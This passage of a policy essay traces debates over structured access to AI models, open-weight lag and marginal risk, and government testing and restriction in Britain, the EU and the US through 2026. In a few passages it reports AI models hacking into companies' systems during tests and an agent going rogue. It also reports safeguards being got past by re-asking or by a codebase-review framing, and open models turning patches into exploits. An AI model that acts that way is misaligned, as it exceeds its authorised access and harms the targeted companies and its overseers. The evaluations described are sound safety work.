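Some attackers have been customers, including the state-linked hackers whom OpenAI and Microsoft caught using GPT-4. But Krikorian is right that people who lose their accounts can turn to an open model. How much revoking access helps therefore depends on how far the open model lags behind the closed one.

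*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest measurement, dated 3 December 2026. It took the leading open models' scores on a general index and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached them. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when the model's weights were released on 4 November, and it grows each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

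The gap seems to be wider for cyberattacks. In October, Barry's comparison for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found the lag given in its title. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a lag of 4 to 7 months in July, shorter than the 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

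Structured access is useful, but its protection is temporary. Closing an attacker's account denies that person the model's abilities for a few months, or longer if other companies keep equally capable models closed. Shevlane's argument that a developer can always change its mind holds for access to the developer's own model, but not for access to the same abilities, since someone else may release a model that has them.

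Krikorian also argued that control is moving from models to the software around them. Developers can use the same open model to run scam calls or a nurse-advice line. The example supports Shevlane as much as Krikorian, because a company hosting the model could spot the scam and close the account.

### Marginal risk

A dangerous model may add little risk if people can already get the same help elsewhere. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed measuring marginal risk, the risk an open model adds beyond that of closed models and existing technology such as search engines.

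Their test has six steps. A researcher identifies a specific threat, such as automated phishing, then assesses how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences cope. The researcher then gathers evidence of what open models add to the threat, asks how easily people could defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies had usually skipped some of these steps, and that the evidence was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for many kinds of misuse. A US agency also used the concept of marginal risk in 2024 when it advised against restricting open weights for the time being.

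The AI Frontiers commentary made a similar complaint in August 2025. It found little evidence that open models were materially increasing catastrophic risk, and argued that governments should restrict them only with strong evidence of a risk that other measures could not reduce at lower cost.

Evidence about what open models can do has improved, at least in cybersecurity. AISI tested the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, and it matched the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused a few tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

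In October 2026, Ament, Edelman and colleagues reported a more practical result, which appears in Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models*. They gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Software makers have long relied on updates reaching users before attackers can exploit what a fix reveals, and this result suggests they now have less time to deliver them.

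These studies provide part of the evidence the marginal-risk test requires by showing that open models can do work useful to attackers, cheaply and with few obstacles. They don't show how much more an attacker gains than from a closed model with its safeguards bypassed, or how much defenders gain from the same tools. AISI's simulated networks also had no active defenders. The case for a real marginal risk in cybersecurity is therefore stronger than it was in 2024, but the size of that risk is still unknown. AISI also warned against applying its results to other fields.

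When developers apply the test to one release at a time, each release can also pass while the total risk keeps rising. Once someone has published a capable model, the next model of similar ability adds little risk by comparison. And because nobody can reverse a release, evidence of harm from the released model would arrive too late to prevent that harm. This is a good reason to test models before release, which even the AI Frontiers commentary was willing to require if necessary.

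### Between open and closed

If tests are to guide release, developers need more than two options. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposed tiers of openness based on how safe a developer can show a model to be. Most models could remain open. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, its developer could let credentialed researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Others could work with the model in a sandbox, without receiving its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

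The sandbox closely resembles structured access. The verified download is closer to Meta's release of LLaMA to approved researchers, which ended in a leak.

Özcan and colleagues also hoped for safeguards that keep working after a model is published. Developers might train a model to resist tampering, make it "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, or encrypt its weights so that only people with a key can modify it. Shevlane had already listed one of the encryption methods that Özcan and colleagues mention, Deep-Lock, among the protections for locally run models in *Structured access*. If such methods worked reliably, developers would have less reason to keep weights on their own servers, but Özcan and colleagues considered them still at an early stage.

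Tiers also require developers to agree on where the thresholds lie. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek had published the weights of R1, whose updated version outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, but there was no common standard for comparing the two. Özcan and colleagues wanted government AI safety institutes to develop one.

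## How have governments used the idea?

The clearest documented link between Shevlane and a government is a footnote in a July 2024 report on whether to restrict open-weight models. President Biden ordered the report in October 2023 from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. In the *Background* chapter, which explains how developers release models, NTIA wrote that layers of structured access can give different people different levels of access at different times, and cited Shevlane's 2022 chapter.

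### A change of meaning

NTIA's example was a developer that gives a model's weights to vetted researchers but not to the general public. This is at best a borderline case of what Shevlane had in mind. In *Structured access*, he judged sending copies to a select group "likely to be less secure" than cloud access. Meta's LLaMA had leaked after such a release the year before NTIA's report. NTIA kept Shevlane's idea of giving different people different permissions but dropped the controls that stop users from copying or altering the model.

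NTIA's *Policy Approaches* stayed closer to Shevlane's original idea. It listed a "structured access regime" among the restrictions a government could impose. The regime would determine who may run a model, fine-tune it or build it into other products. *Policy Approaches* cited a comment from the research organisation RAND, which described APIs as the most common approach to structured access.

Other commenters to NTIA also used the term. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024) urged the government to consider "staged and structured access", with a bias towards openness. The group took the idea from Bucknall and Trager, whom it cited, and saw it mainly as a way to open up closed models, for example by letting outsiders fine-tune them in a controlled setting. Another commenter, Anthony Barrett, wanted developers to begin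 with structured access and publish the weights only if no serious harm emerged. So within one consultation, the term was used for restricting open models, opening up closed ones and holding a trial period before publication.

### Why NTIA advised against restrictions

NTIA compared three policies for "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public safety. The government could restrict access to their weights, monitor the models and prepare to act, or accept and even promote openness.

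Restrictions might include a ban on publishing weights, export controls, compulsory staged release or a structured access regime. NTIA thought these restrictions could make it harder to use models trained on biological data to develop weapons, and could stop rival states from building on American models.

It also listed many drawbacks. Outsiders would find it harder to examine advanced models, which would slow research on safety and interpretability. Investment and talent might move abroad. If other countries kept publishing weights, the risks would remain whatever the United States did. A rule aimed at the largest models would miss some existing harms, since people make sexual abuse imagery with models well below NTIA's threshold of 10 billion parameters. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers the publication of weights.

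NTIA noted that these drawbacks depend on the kind of restriction, but it didn't assess structured access separately from a ban. The difference matters most for research, because a ban on publishing weights would leave outside scientists with whatever access companies chose to sell. Under structured access, companies could be required to provide the fine-tuning and other functions that Bucknall and Trager recommended.

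Promoting openness, perhaps with subsidies or government purchasing rules, would burden developers least. But NTIA thought a hands-off policy would leave the government less able to understand or respond to new risks.

NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government to monitor open weights rather than restrict them "at this time". The government would gather and evaluate evidence, and keep the option of restricting some classes of model later. The main reason was the limited evidence. NTIA counted only the marginal risk of open weights, including what future models would add to those already public, and researchers had mostly studied models that were already released.

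NTIA acknowledged that, under this recommendation, evidence for a restriction might appear only after a developer had released the model. Monitoring is therefore most useful if the government can examine models, including closed ones, before release, and to do that it needs its own access.

### Testing by agreement in Britain

Britain had already created a state institute to test advanced models. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) justified this partly on the grounds that some national security tests require knowledge that only governments hold. The institute would depend on access to companies' systems, but the government gave it no power to demand that access. Leading companies had promised its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, "priority access", and the government said it would seek the same for the institute.

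The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), is not a regulator. It does not certify models as safe and is not responsible for decisions to release them, so a company can receive a worrying result from AISI and still launch the model.

The voluntary arrangement has nonetheless given AISI a lot of access. Sandle reported for Reuters in August 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others voluntarily gave AISI models before deployment. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said this covered almost every frontier model from Western companies. Outsiders can't easily check his claim. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a question in January about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the kind of access that Google DeepMind gave it to Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on testing.

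In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, proposed a regulator with legal powers to compel access, set conditions for public release and intervene when it finds harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had gone rogue, and Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Narayan told Reuters that Britain would consider regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public.

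The institute's founding document does not use the term "structured access" or cite Shevlane. The institute's work resembles his proposal that governments require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access, although Britain has obtained much of that access without requiring it.

### The EU code

The European Union has given testing a firmer legal basis. Its AI Act (2024) requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations does so. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to test these models themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. They can forgo the independent tests if a model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they can't find a suitable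 evaluator. They also agree to give outside evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

The code binds only its signatories, and signing is voluntary. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and demonstrate compliance by other means. The Act also allows the European Commission to conduct its own evaluations of a model and to request access to it through an API or other technical means. The Commission can fine a company that refuses, which AISI cannot do.

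There is no documented link between the code and Shevlane. After the code was published, Charnock and colleagues, who cite him, matched their three access levels to phrases in it. Their paper is evidence of how researchers interpret the code, but not of where its drafters got their ideas.

### The June 2026 executive order

The United States also began with voluntary testing. Early in 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with leading developers to test their models before release through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In April, Anthropic said that its model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities, and the White House drafted an executive order to set up a more formal process.

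President Trump called off the signing in May about three hours before the ceremony. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that his former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly told him some in the industry feared a voluntary system would turn into licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein were more worried about the lack of a settled process. They expected the government to obtain access through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case, and to overreach after a serious incident.

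Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) cut the early-access window from the draft's 90 days to 30. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and officials would choose together. These partners would get early access so that they could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. All of this was voluntary, and the order stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licensing.

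### Two models withdrawn

Ten days later the government used a different law. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

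The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws without any trick. It also pointed out that the US government, AISI and private testers had helped to probe the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent process set out in statute. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said in a notice quoted by Willison (2026) that it would begin restoring access the next day.

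Because Anthropic hosted Fable, it could withdraw the model from hundreds of millions of people within hours. This was a crude use of that control, since Shevlane imagined developers adjusting permissions for particular users and uses, and here everyone lost access because of a rule about nationality.

An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called export law a "strained fit" for this purpose, partly because the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. A customer of a hosted model has only potential access to answers the model has not yet produced. Shevlane's distinction between receiving information and using a tool helps explain the difficulty, since export rules were written largely for transfers of information or goods.

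### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to selected organisations through its API and its coding tool, Codex. Axios described the partners as "government-approved", but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that the company had shared their participation with the government. OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

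OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position. Fortune (2026) drew the same contrast. General release followed on 9 July. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied that the government had approved the release, since no such permission "is required or granted".

Adam Conner disagreed in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank critical of the administration. He argued that the government was in effect deciding what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. OpenAI had reason to treat the request as more than a request, since Anthropic had lost two models two weeks earlier. But an ordinary licensing system publishes its conditions and lets companies appeal its decisions. The American arrangement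 did neither, which weakens the case for calling it a licensing system and also makes it harder to defend.

### Access standards without publication

These events resemble Shevlane's suggestion that governments set standards for "what capabilities should be made available, in what form, to whom". Officials influenced who received GPT-5.6, and the partners used it through an interface while OpenAI kept the weights. No source shows that anyone in the administration drew on Shevlane, and the executive order does not use the term "structured access". OpenAI had limited access to GPT-3 in a similar way in 2020, before he named the practice, so this arrangement could have arisen without his chapter.

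Shevlane hoped that legal backing would make decisions about access more legitimate and more uniform. The US government's decisions in June 2026 did neither, because it treated two companies very differently within two weeks and applied no public standard. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, and the AI Now Institute noted that only the participating companies would know the details.

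Secrecy also makes the choice of trusted partners open to abuse. Conner's example was an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access before an election and denies it to the Democrats. Shevlane had suggested that developers might refuse AI to governments that wanted it for repression, but he said less about a government that controls access for its own advantage. Conner wanted Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, subject to disclosure and court review. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), which cites Shevlane, proposes that regulators administer tiers of access.

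By October the framework was still unpublished. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with other governments. The second question matters to Britain because AISI depends on models from American companies. The June directive against Anthropic covered foreign nationals outside the United States and, as Anthropic described it, contained no exception for an allied government's testers.
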